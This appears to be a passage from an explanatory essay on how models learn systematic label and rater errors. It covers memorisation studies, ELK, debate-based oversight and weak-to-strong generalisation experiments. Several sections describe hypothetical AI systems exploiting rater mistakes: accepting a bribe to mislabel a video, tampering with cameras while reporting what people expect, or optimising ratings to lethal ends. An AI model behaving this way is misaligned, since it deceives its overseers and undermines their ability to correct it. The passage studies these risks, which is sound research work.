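A language model can also repeat a minority error without having memorised anything. It writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, and chatbots commonly draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. As with the mislabelled wolves, these draws repeat the error at the rate the model has learned, even when its most probable answer is right.

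Developers can reduce this by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a split of 80 to 20 becomes about 94 to 6. Developers can also sample many answers and keep the most common one, if the answers are easy to compare, as numbers are. When the wrong answer is the more common one, both methods make it even more frequent.

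Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a model samples a wrong step 2 per cent of the time, an answer with fifty independent steps has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Nakkiran and Bansal tested only classifiers, so we can only infer that language models trained to a perfect fit would behave the same way. How much a language model memorises also depends on how many times it is trained on the same data. Developers often use most of the initial training text only once or a few times, which is closer to early stopping than to a perfect fit. They may repeat the smaller datasets used in later training more often, which gives the model more opportunity to fit individual mistakes.

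### Rare truths and rare errors

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that preventing memorisation altogether would reduce accuracy, because some correct labels can only be learned by memorising them.

A training set might contain one correctly labelled photograph of a black wolf, with all its other wolves grey. Black wolves look more like certain dogs than like grey wolves, so a network can't work out the label from the other examples. If it memorises this one, it will probably do better on other black wolves. But if the photograph actually showed a black dog that an annotator had mislabelled as a wolf, the network couldn't distinguish this case from the first, because it would have no similar examples to check the label against.

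Feldman's formal argument divides the data into many small groups of similar cases. A single training example from a group isn't enough to determine whether the group is merely uncommon, so that more cases will turn up later, or so rare that the example will never be useful. When the data have a long tail, meaning that uncommon groups together make up a large share of cases, memorising the useful examples helps the learner more than memorising the useless ones harms it.

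He calculated the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the most common group is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their groups. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15 per cent with ten classes.

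The same reasoning applies to a label that may be wrong. If it is the only evidence about a group and is more likely to be right than any other label, a learner should memorise it. If the group has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They scored each training example by how much training on it raised the probability that a network would give its recorded label. To estimate these scores for ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. About 32 per cent of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The high-scoring images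 were a mix of unusual and mislabelled examples, as the theory predicts.

They also found 1,298 test images, about 2.6 per cent of the test set, for which one training image made a significant difference. In most of the pairs they inspected, the training and test images looked alike. Memorising a rare example seems to help with similar cases, although the effect on overall accuracy was modest.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that memorisation may lower performance when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match typical datasets.

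Human ratings of chatbot answers probably have a long tail too, since people make many unusual requests. If a dataset contains only one rating for some kind of request, a reward model cannot distinguish a correct rating from a mistake. Training that suppresses memorisation would therefore lose the rare correct ratings along with the mistaken ones.

### How language models store wrong answers

Experiments on small language models show what happens inside a network that has memorised a wrong answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5 per cent of them a random wrong answer. For example, the model might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The researchers made every digit of each wrong answer differ from the corresponding digit of the correct sum, so that adding correctly could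 not help the model produce it.

About 4,000 steps into training, the model gave the right answer to nearly all of the corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers. The researchers scored the first digit of each answer. After about 5,000 steps, the model began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still got almost all new sums right.

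To see whether the model still worked out the correct sum, the researchers decoded its internal state after each layer as if it were the final output. After the second layer, this gave the correct first digit for about 50 per cent of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong one for about 10 per cent. After the third layer, these figures were about 0 and 100 per cent. The model seems to have computed the correct answer and then overridden it. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the rest of the answer with almost perfect accuracy.

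A second task required the model to combine two facts, as in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Recalling a memorised wrong answer to this question does not require identifying Adam's mentor. But when Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the model's internal state, it became substantially worse at recalling the wrong answer. They concluded that memorisation builds on the model's reasoning mechanisms. This may explain why small changes to a prompt can disrupt a memorised answer, since the correct computation is still there when the override fails.

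Du and colleagues tested noise rates of only 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and they expect performance on new cases to collapse at higher rates. They also don't claim that a network always learns the general rule before memorising its training data. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network memorises the data first and learns the rule only much later.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports another exception, also in arithmetic. Very early in training, models often memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones, so stopping early may not always avoid the errors. Even with about 80 per cent noise, the models recovered the underlying rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it in their answers. Current tools for analysing individual neurons could not fully separate the rule from the memorised errors.

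## Why are systematic errors harder to absorb than random ones?

Random errors scatter across the data, so the right label usually remains the most common one for every kind of input. Systematic errors can concentrate on one kind of input and make the wrong label the most common one there.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels in a dataset are wrong and that every input has one clear answer. If the errors are uniformly random, a network with enough data can still get every input right. Now suppose the labellers make all their mistakes on one recognisable fifth of the inputs, where they give the same wrong label slightly more than half the time. The network gets that whole fifth wrong, although the overall noise rate is still about 10 per cent.

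### Yudkowsky's point 20

Yudkowsky objects to the argument from digits in the twentieth point of *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles to alignment on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In his view, the best explanation of the ratings is a psychological one that covers both what raters want and when they make mistakes, and it correctly predicts high scores for answers that exploit those mistakes.

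He adds that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised these ratings would kill the raters. This is a claim about optimisation, and someone could reject it while accepting that models learn raters' errors.

### The cost of listing the errors

Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, makes "compactly describable" precise. One idealised learner looks for the shortest complete account of its data, including any exceptions to the rules it proposes.

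Take n labels from two classes, of which a share e are wrong. A learner that knows the true rule can account for the recorded labels by stating that rule and then listing the exceptions. The list takes about n × H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose which labels are wrong, divided by the number of labels. With more than two classes the list is longer, because it also has to include what each wrong label is.

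If 1 per cent of 100,000 labels are wrong, listing the errors takes about 8,080 bits, or roughly eight bits per error. Any rule that identifies the same 1,000 errors in fewer bits gives a shorter description of the data, so the idealised learner prefers it. A 1,000-bit rule, about as long as an English sentence stored at eight bits per character, is shorter than the list once about 86 labels are wrong.

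A short rule can almost never describe random errors, because there are far more patterns of errors than short descriptions. Fewer than one in a million of the possible patterns has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a full list of the errors.

The list of errors gets longer as the dataset grows, but the rule stays the same length. At a steady error rate of 1 per cent, a 1,000-bit rule is shorter than the list once the dataset exceeds about 12,400 labels, and a 100,000-bit rule is shorter after about 1.24 million. More data therefore helps a learner average out random errors, but it also justifies learning more complicated systematic ones.

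Even an imperfect rule can save bits. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule flags 2,000 of the 100,000 inputs, including 900 of the 1,000 with wrong labels. The learner still has to list which flagged labels are wrong and where the other 100 errors are, but the total falls to about 4,120 bits, roughly half the length of the plain list. Only 45 per cent of the flagged labels are wrong in this example, so a learner that knows the rule still gives the right top-1 prediction for every flagged input.

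The description-length calculation shows which errors a learner could benefit from picking up, but not which ones a particular network will pick up. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, never compares the lengths of competing rules. Networks can memorise random labels, for which no short rule exists, and they can fail to find a short rule that doesn't suit their architecture.

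### Two decks of cards

A commenter on Davis's dialogue illustrated the difference with two decks of cards. Every card in deck A is marked 0, and every card in deck B is marked 1. Someone then swaps a third of each deck with the other, so deck A is two-thirds 0s and deck B is two-thirds 1s.

If the decks are well shuffled, the best prediction for deck A is always 0, so a learner trained on the mixed decks would get every card in the original ones right. But if the wrong cards come at regular intervals, so that deck A runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, a learner that keeps track of position will predict a 1 at every third card and be right for only two-thirds of the original deck. The commenter's own sequence, 1, 1, 0, also makes the wrong card more common than the right one, but the regular order does harm even when the noise rate stays the same.

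A learner that could not track position would do better here, because both versions of the deck would look shuffled to it and it would always predict 0. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends partly on what the learner can detect.

### Where the errors fall

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues generated artificial points on a plane from up to ten partly overlapping classes, so they knew the true probability of each class at every point. They corrupted the labels in several ways, trained a small network on each version and tested it on clean labels.

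When the errors did not depend on the point's position, the network stayed accurate until the noise rate was close to the theoretical limit. That limit is s/(s + 1) when the errors are spread evenly over s wrong labels, or 67 per cent for two wrong labels.

Label errors that depended on a point's position in feature space could do harm at much lower noise rates. In the worst case Oyen and colleagues tested, the points farthest from the class boundaries each received their most plausible wrong label, and accuracy fell significantly at noise rates of only 10 and 20 per cent. A classifier would otherwise classify these points with the most confidence, and a cluster of wrong labels among them creates a false boundary. Methods designed to cope with label noise also lost accuracy when the noise depended on the input.

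People who label photographs probably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous ones, near the true boundaries, so this worst case may be unusual for images. It seems to fit ratings of factual answers better, because raters who share a false belief can be confidently wrong about a question with a clear answer.

### Errors that only some networks can learn

In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the harm depends on the network as well as the noise. They put a pink pixel in one of ten places on each CIFAR-10 photograph and made its position the correct label. They then replaced some of these labels with the photograph's original class, so a picture of a cat with the pixel in position 4 might be labelled "cat" instead of 4. They trained a convolutional network, which is good at recognising objects, and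 a fully connected network, which is much worse at it, until each fitted nearly all its training labels.

| Labels replaced by the photograph's class | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |
| 100% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The percentages in the last two columns show how often each network gave the pixel's position on new images. At 75 per cent replacement, the photograph's class determined three labels out of four. A learner that followed the most common label would have ignored the pixel and scored about 10 per cent. The fully connected network scored 60 per cent, probably because it could barely recognise the objects and so could not distinguish most of the misleading labels from random ones.

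The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the convolutional network also needed far more examples than the fully connected network to learn the pixel rule from clean labels. With 80 per cent uniform noise, its accuracy was no better than chance, while the fully connected network still scored 98 per cent. Its poor results therefore partly reflect difficulty learning the correct rule, not only how readily it learns the wrong one.

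Li and colleagues also trained networks on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Each point had a number attached, and the task was to find the largest. The wrong labels instead gave the number of links at the most connected point. The study compared three network designs, one of which could not have learned this wrong rule because it ignored links. When most labels were wrong, all three designs made large errors.

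The researchers then used a small set of clean labels to fit a simple linear model to each network's internal state just before its final stage. This reduced the error about tenfold for the network that ignored links and about a thousandfold for another design that suited the correct rule. It made almost no difference for the third, which was better suited to counting links. Training on the wrong labels had left useful information about the right answer inside the first two networks but not the third.

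An experiment on photographs had a similar result. With 80 per cent of labels swapped between similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, an 18-layer network classified only 56 per cent of new images correctly, even with a specialised method for noisy labels. A linear model fitted to the network's internal state with clean labels got 94 per cent right. The network had therefore learned to tell the classes apart, and most of its errors came from giving them the wrong names. This supports the commenter on the digit experiments who argued that a network trained to call a 1 a 7 may still recognise 1s, although correcting the names requires trustworthy labels.

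### When raters make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several people to label each item and take the majority answer. This works well when people make their mistakes independently. But if 30 per cent of abnormal cells look normal to everyone, the majority answer will miss them, however many people vote.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined whether voting corrects annotators' tendency to miss rare cases. They analysed an experiment in which university students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones on average. Because wrong answers on these cells slightly outnumbered right ones, the miss rate under majority voting rose as the panels grew from one student to seven.

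In a second experiment, 290 users of a medical labelling app classified cells, a fifth of which were cancerous, and received feedback on a separate set of images with known answers. When a fifth of the cells in that set were also cancerous and the users answered yes or no, panels of nine missed 28 per cent of the cancerous cells. Image networks trained on the panels' labels missed 24 per cent of the cancerous cells in new images, so they inherited most of the panels' bias.

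The researchers could correct much of the bias because it was regular. They asked other users for the probability that each cell was cancerous, adjusted each person's answers using images with known labels, and averaged the adjusted answers nine at a time. These averages were still too low. For example, about three-quarters of the cells with an average probability between 29 and 43 per cent were cancerous. Adjusting the averages in the same way cut the miss rate to about 9 per cent, with false alarms on about 3 per cent of healthy cells. This method required images with known labels, and developers often don't have equivalent known answers for a chatbot's advice.

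Raters can also have individual habits. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examined 15 people who had scored summaries for OpenAI's research on learning from human feedback. Some were consistently harsh or lenient, and one seemed to avoid the ends of the scale. In the raw averages, the best model trained with human feedback ranked third among the models. After a statistical adjustment for these habits, two such models ranked above all the other models and above the summaries written by people. The paper presents the analysis as a proof of concept, and many summaries had only one rater.

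Harshness should matter less in preference data, since a harsh rater is usually harsh to both answers. Harshness also varies from rater to rater, so a larger panel reduces its effect, unlike that of a bias all the raters share.

AI raters may not solve this problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for alignment research, warns that the work of agents with the same weights and training data may be more correlated than the work of different people. It also argues that optimisation will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

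### Predicting the rater or describing the thing

A model that reproduces human errors might have learned to predict people's answers instead of answering the question. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the difference in 2015 with two hypothetical systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would choose, while the other learns how descriptions relate to videos, much as people do, and chooses a description that fits.

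The two systems give ordinary videos the same labels. But suppose a video consists of a message offering the viewer $100 to label it an apple. A person might accept the offer, so the system that predicts people's labels may output "apple". The other system has no basis for that label, because the video doesn't show an apple.

Christiano thought the result might depend on how the learner searches. A search for short computer programs would tend to find the system that predicts people, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the one that models the video. This is probably because a short program can describe a person even if it takes a very long time to run, whereas a circuit needs hardware for every step of the calculation.

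*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem. In its hypothetical setup, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is how to get it to report that information.

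In the usual example, the AI system guards a diamond. Its developers train a component called the reporter to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for simple situations they can judge. Two very different reporters could fit these answers.

- A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond.
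- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing image on a screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

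When every training answer is correct, the human simulator and the direct translator match the answers equally well. Systematic human errors favor the human simulator, because it predicts them and the direct translator doesn't. Random slips give it no advantage, because even a perfect model of the person can't predict when they will happen. So a few systematic errors could matter more than many random ones, if training is sensitive enough to respond to them.

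To favor the direct translator over the human simulator, ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or change a lot with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what the person can see, then answering as if that world were real. Its answers would vary more but would still not report the predictor's latent knowledge. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this modified version is too, so a preference for simple or fast reporters wouldn't rule it out.

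### Would training find the raters' errors?

In the discussion below Davis's dialogue, Simplicia replies that an argument about perfect learning doesn't settle what real training produces. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, then adjust it for a comparatively short time using human feedback. She thinks current models reason with human concepts more than they reason about their raters. For example, a model that can explain bribery when asked doesn't necessarily search for ways to bribe anyone.

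Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, answers that a model doesn't need superhuman intelligence to notice that a bribe might work. People understand this easily, and any learner with a similar sense of what is simple should too. Such a learner can also pick up raters' mistakes one at a time, long before it has a complete model of a person. He expects pretraining on internet text to make this easier.

A rule such as "raters like detailed citations and rarely check them" has a short description only for a learner that already knows what raters and citations are. A network that starts from random weights would have to learn those concepts first, but a pretrained model might already represent the rule, so training would only have to select it. If selecting it took 10 bits, the rule would shorten the total description in the earlier example even if it explained only one error, because identifying one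 wrong label among 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

Pretraining also makes the right answers easier to learn, but training still favors learning the errors. A model that has learned all the right answers predicts the ratings better if it also learns when raters make mistakes.

Simplicia's case is stronger if training is brief. Networks tend to learn widely shared patterns before exceptions, so brief training might bring out a pretrained model's existing knowledge of the right answers and leave most of the raters' errors unlearned. The pixel experiment also shows that a network can learn a correct rule that is easy for it even when most labels follow another rule. But that network was bad at recognising the objects behind the wrong labels. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, so they may be well suited to learning both rules. Researchers can test this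 more directly by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

An error that affects a whole type of question is also a widely shared pattern, so stopping training early protects less against it. Whether the network learns the error probably depends on how many questions it affects, how consistently raters make it, and how readily the pretrained model represents the right answer.

### Designing oversight around unknown errors

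Developers could design supervision that still works when some human answers are systematically wrong. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person judges the smaller questions on which their arguments depend.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a version of debate for this purpose. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.

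1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than the share ε.
2. Whenever the debate turns to a question in this set, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. Alice has to win the debate despite these changes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions of that size. The people's real mistakes form one such set, so they can't overturn her argument. The set could be far too large for Bob to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up, then checking on a sample of questions that the copy doesn't exceed its allowance.

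The share ε depends on which questions are counted. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally meet but wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters bring up. The post acknowledges this problem. Measuring errors on the debaters' questions would address it, but would make it much harder to defend the assumption that people get nearly all of them right.

A reader of the post raised another difficulty, which is that Bob might choose his set after learning what the debate is about. With a million possible questions and an ε of 1 per cent, he could change 10,000 answers. If Alice's argument depended on fifty questions, he could change the answers to all fifty, so she might lose even when she was right and the people had made no mistakes.

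The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of larger or more expert teams, where possible. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would base ε on what keeps debate useful, regardless of the real error rate.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten arguments that share one mistaken assumption can look like ten independent reasons to accept a conclusion.

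Earlier experiments with simple oversight methods may also have made these methods look more effective than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed some of this work in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink as models become more capable.

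## Does a stronger model copy the mistakes of a weaker supervisor?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than its supervisor, but less accurate than it would have been with true labels. It copies some of the supervisor's mistakes and corrects others. In experiments so far, it was most likely to copy the mistakes it could easily predict.

### Training a large model on a small model's labels

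To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Each experiment had four steps.

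1. Train the small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with true labels.
2. Have it label the other half.
3. Train the larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

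share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores zero, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100 per cent.

In one of the experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6 per cent of the ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a linear classifier that used features from DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. It scored 74.9 per cent when trained on true labels and 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on true labels, or about 42 per cent.

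A student built on a weaker version of DINO scored only 60.7 per cent, but its ceiling was 63.7 per cent, so it recovered about 58 per cent of the gap between its supervisor's score and that ceiling. A student can recover a large share of the gap simply because the gap is small.

The main experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | What the student had to do | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
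| 22 language datasets | Answer two-way questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

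Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, although they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. But the results were worst for reward modelling, the task most like the one alignment researchers worry about. The "true" labels for that task were themselves human preferences, so the experiment couldn't show whether a student can do better than human raters.

In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than they had before the extra training. The pretraining data included many games by fairly strong players, and training on the supervisor's bad moves probably made that knowledge harder to use.

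Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

### Signs of copying

Burns and colleagues often found that the rate at which a student agreed with its supervisor was noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, and this happened on all three kinds of task. These students were repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes, because a student that agreed only when the supervisor was right could not have a rate of agreement above the supervisor's accuracy.

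Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited data.

Changes during training provide more direct evidence of copying. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen every training example once. The student was therefore learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples, rather than memorising individual examples over repeated passes, as the image classifiers in earlier experiments did.

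Stopping training at the best moment raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment required checking the student against true labels, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained about a third as much.

### The same number of errors in different patterns

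An appendix to the paper examines the pattern of errors separately from their number. In one experiment, supervisors and students were linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions. Their input was a list of numbers a language model had computed to represent the question and answer. A supervisor could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use more of it and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor.

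The researchers then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and this time the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the student reached about the supervisor's accuracy before the extra errors. So the student averaged out the random errors but copied the systematic ones.

They also made several sets of labels for the language tasks, all with the same error rate. The wrong labels fell on randomly chosen questions in one set, on the longest questions in another, and in another on the questions that a model trained on true labels answered most confidently. The share recovered varied greatly between these sets. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout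 training.

In the most extreme test, every question came with a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. The average share recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

These tests matter because the main results could be too optimistic about human supervision. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to predict the answers of a particular small model.

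The tasks may also have helped the students. People discuss questions like these online, so the pretraining data may have included the answers or something close to them. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out because no human text demonstrates it. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because DINO was pretrained without class labels and its students still improved on AlexNet.

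### How much of the error is copying?

The commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* who disagreed about handwritten digits also disagreed about these experiments. The one who thought the digit results counted against Yudkowsky's objection cited the experiments as further evidence, because stronger students did better with the same supervisor. The critic replied that copying the supervisor's mistakes was already what limited the students most, and gave a rough estimate from the paper's plots of the language tasks.

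- The supervisor is right about 60 per cent of the time.
- When it is right, the student agrees with it about 90 per cent of the time. The student is therefore wrong on the other 10 per cent of these cases, or 6 per cent of all questions.
- When it is wrong, the student agrees with it about 70 per cent of the time, which makes the student wrong on another 28 per cent of all questions.

On these figures, the student is wrong 34 per cent of the time, and the critic attributed 28 of those 34 points to copying.

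The inputs are approximate because Burns and colleagues give the underlying values only in plots. Agreement on mistakes also depended heavily on the student's size, so the critic chose 70 per cent as a middle value. The estimate fits the paper's general finding that students agree with their supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, since it implies 82 per cent agreement with a supervisor that is 60 per cent accurate.

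Another commenter objected that attributing all 28 points to copying assumes a student trained on true labels would have made no mistakes on those questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and similar models tend to have similar weaknesses. A student about the same size as its supervisor would give much the same answers even without seeing the supervisor's labels. On a question with two possible answers, even a student that guessed at random would repeat half of the supervisor's mistakes.

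The student's score should be compared with the ceiling, which is the score it would reach if trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues measure the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers. On language tasks, this was typically about half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and about a quarter when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. If a supervisor scores 60 per cent and its student 66, recovering half the gap implies a ceiling of 72 per cent, while recovering a quarter implies 84.

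| Share recovered | Implied ceiling | Student's errors | Errors with true labels | Extra errors from weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 34% | 28% | 6 points |
| 25% | 84% | 34% | 16% | 18 points |

So weak labels might account for about a sixth to just over half of the student's errors. That is well below the critic's 28 points, though at the upper end weak labels would still be the largest single cause of error. The objector also thought the experiments gave limited reassurance, mainly because students copied easily predicted errors in the experiments reported in the appendix.

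Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a more capable student would get more of those questions right in any case. But the falling agreement does suggest that, with these supervisors, students did not mainly use their extra capacity to learn the supervisor's errors.

Another commenter considered what would happen if students kept getting stronger while the weak supervisor stayed the same. The commenter expected that developers could usually keep performance from falling by stopping training at the right time and having raters judge how the model worked, not only its results. But a stronger student might learn the supervisor's errors sooner, so developers would have to stop earlier and earlier, and performance would level off. The commenter was not certain of this, because it depends on whether stronger students speed up more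 at learning the errors than at learning the task.

The chess results look somewhat like this plateau. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy was nearly the same for students of every size, although the chess experiments did not use early stopping. On the language tasks, accuracy kept rising with student size.

### Why a student can correct its supervisor

A student can be more accurate than its labels if copying a mistake in them would force it to get other labels wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call this pseudolabel correction in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A pseudolabel is a label that a model has assigned.

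Suppose a supervisor labels ten differently worded versions of the same question, and the wording causes it to get three of them wrong. A student strong enough to treat the versions as equivalent will give them all the same answer. The right answer conflicts with three of the supervisor's labels and the wrong one with seven, so the student fits the labels best by answering all ten correctly, including the three that the supervisor got wrong.

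The general condition, called expansion, requires wrongly labelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, meaning inputs that the student tends to treat the same way. Lang and colleagues prove a bound on the student's error under this condition. They also show that researchers can check it on a finite dataset, and report evidence that it holds in practice.

By the same reasoning, correction would fail if the supervisor had got seven of the ten questions wrong, because the best fit would then be the wrong answer for all ten. It could also fail if all the mistakes were on long questions, because a student that could tell long questions from short ones could fit every mistake without contradicting any correct label. This is consistent with the appendix to Burns and colleagues, in which students quickly learned the errors on long questions.

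A student can also learn to answer questions that its supervisor leaves unlabelled, which Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes both effects to overlap points, inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For example, a weak spam filter might recognise spelling mistakes but not forged sender addresses. Some spam has both. The weak filter labels those messages correctly, and a stronger filter trained on its labels can learn that forged addresses also indicate spam. It can then catch well-spelled spam that the weak filter missed.

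### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

For tasks where the answer is a number, researchers have linked the student's improvement to how far it disagrees with its supervisor, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts. Write f for the true answers, w for the supervisor's and s for the student's, and measure the distance between any two by their average squared difference. Suppose that the student can represent the true answers, that any weighted average of two functions it can represent is also one it can represent, and that training finds the representable function closest to w. Geometry then guarantees that

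distance(s, f) ≤ distance(w, f) − distance(s, w)

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student ends up at a distance of 0.10 from the supervisor, the student's error is at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The part of the supervisor's answers that the student could not match was entirely error, so leaving it out brought the student closer to the truth. If the student were flexible enough to match the supervisor perfectly, the distance would be zero and the formula would guarantee no improvement.

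This need not conflict with the language experiments, in which larger students copied less, because the errors a student learns depend on the training it actually receives as well as on what it could represent in principle. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that theorists have given the student to explain its success: greater capacity, stronger or different regularisation (constraints that discourage complicated solutions), and training that stops before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. It also considers whether the student needs any such advantage.

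In simple models, a student can improve greatly on its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses two-layer networks in which the student is wider than its supervisor. Under certain assumptions about the data and the task, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would reduce the student's a hundredfold. For some other tasks and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

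In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyze a simplified model of classification in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the conditions, a student trained on those labels either succeeds or ends up guessing too.

These results show that a stronger model can correct its supervisor's mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* notes that much of the earlier theory relies on abstract assumptions and typically does not guarantee that practical, gradient-based training would produce the improvement.

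### Encouraging the student to disagree

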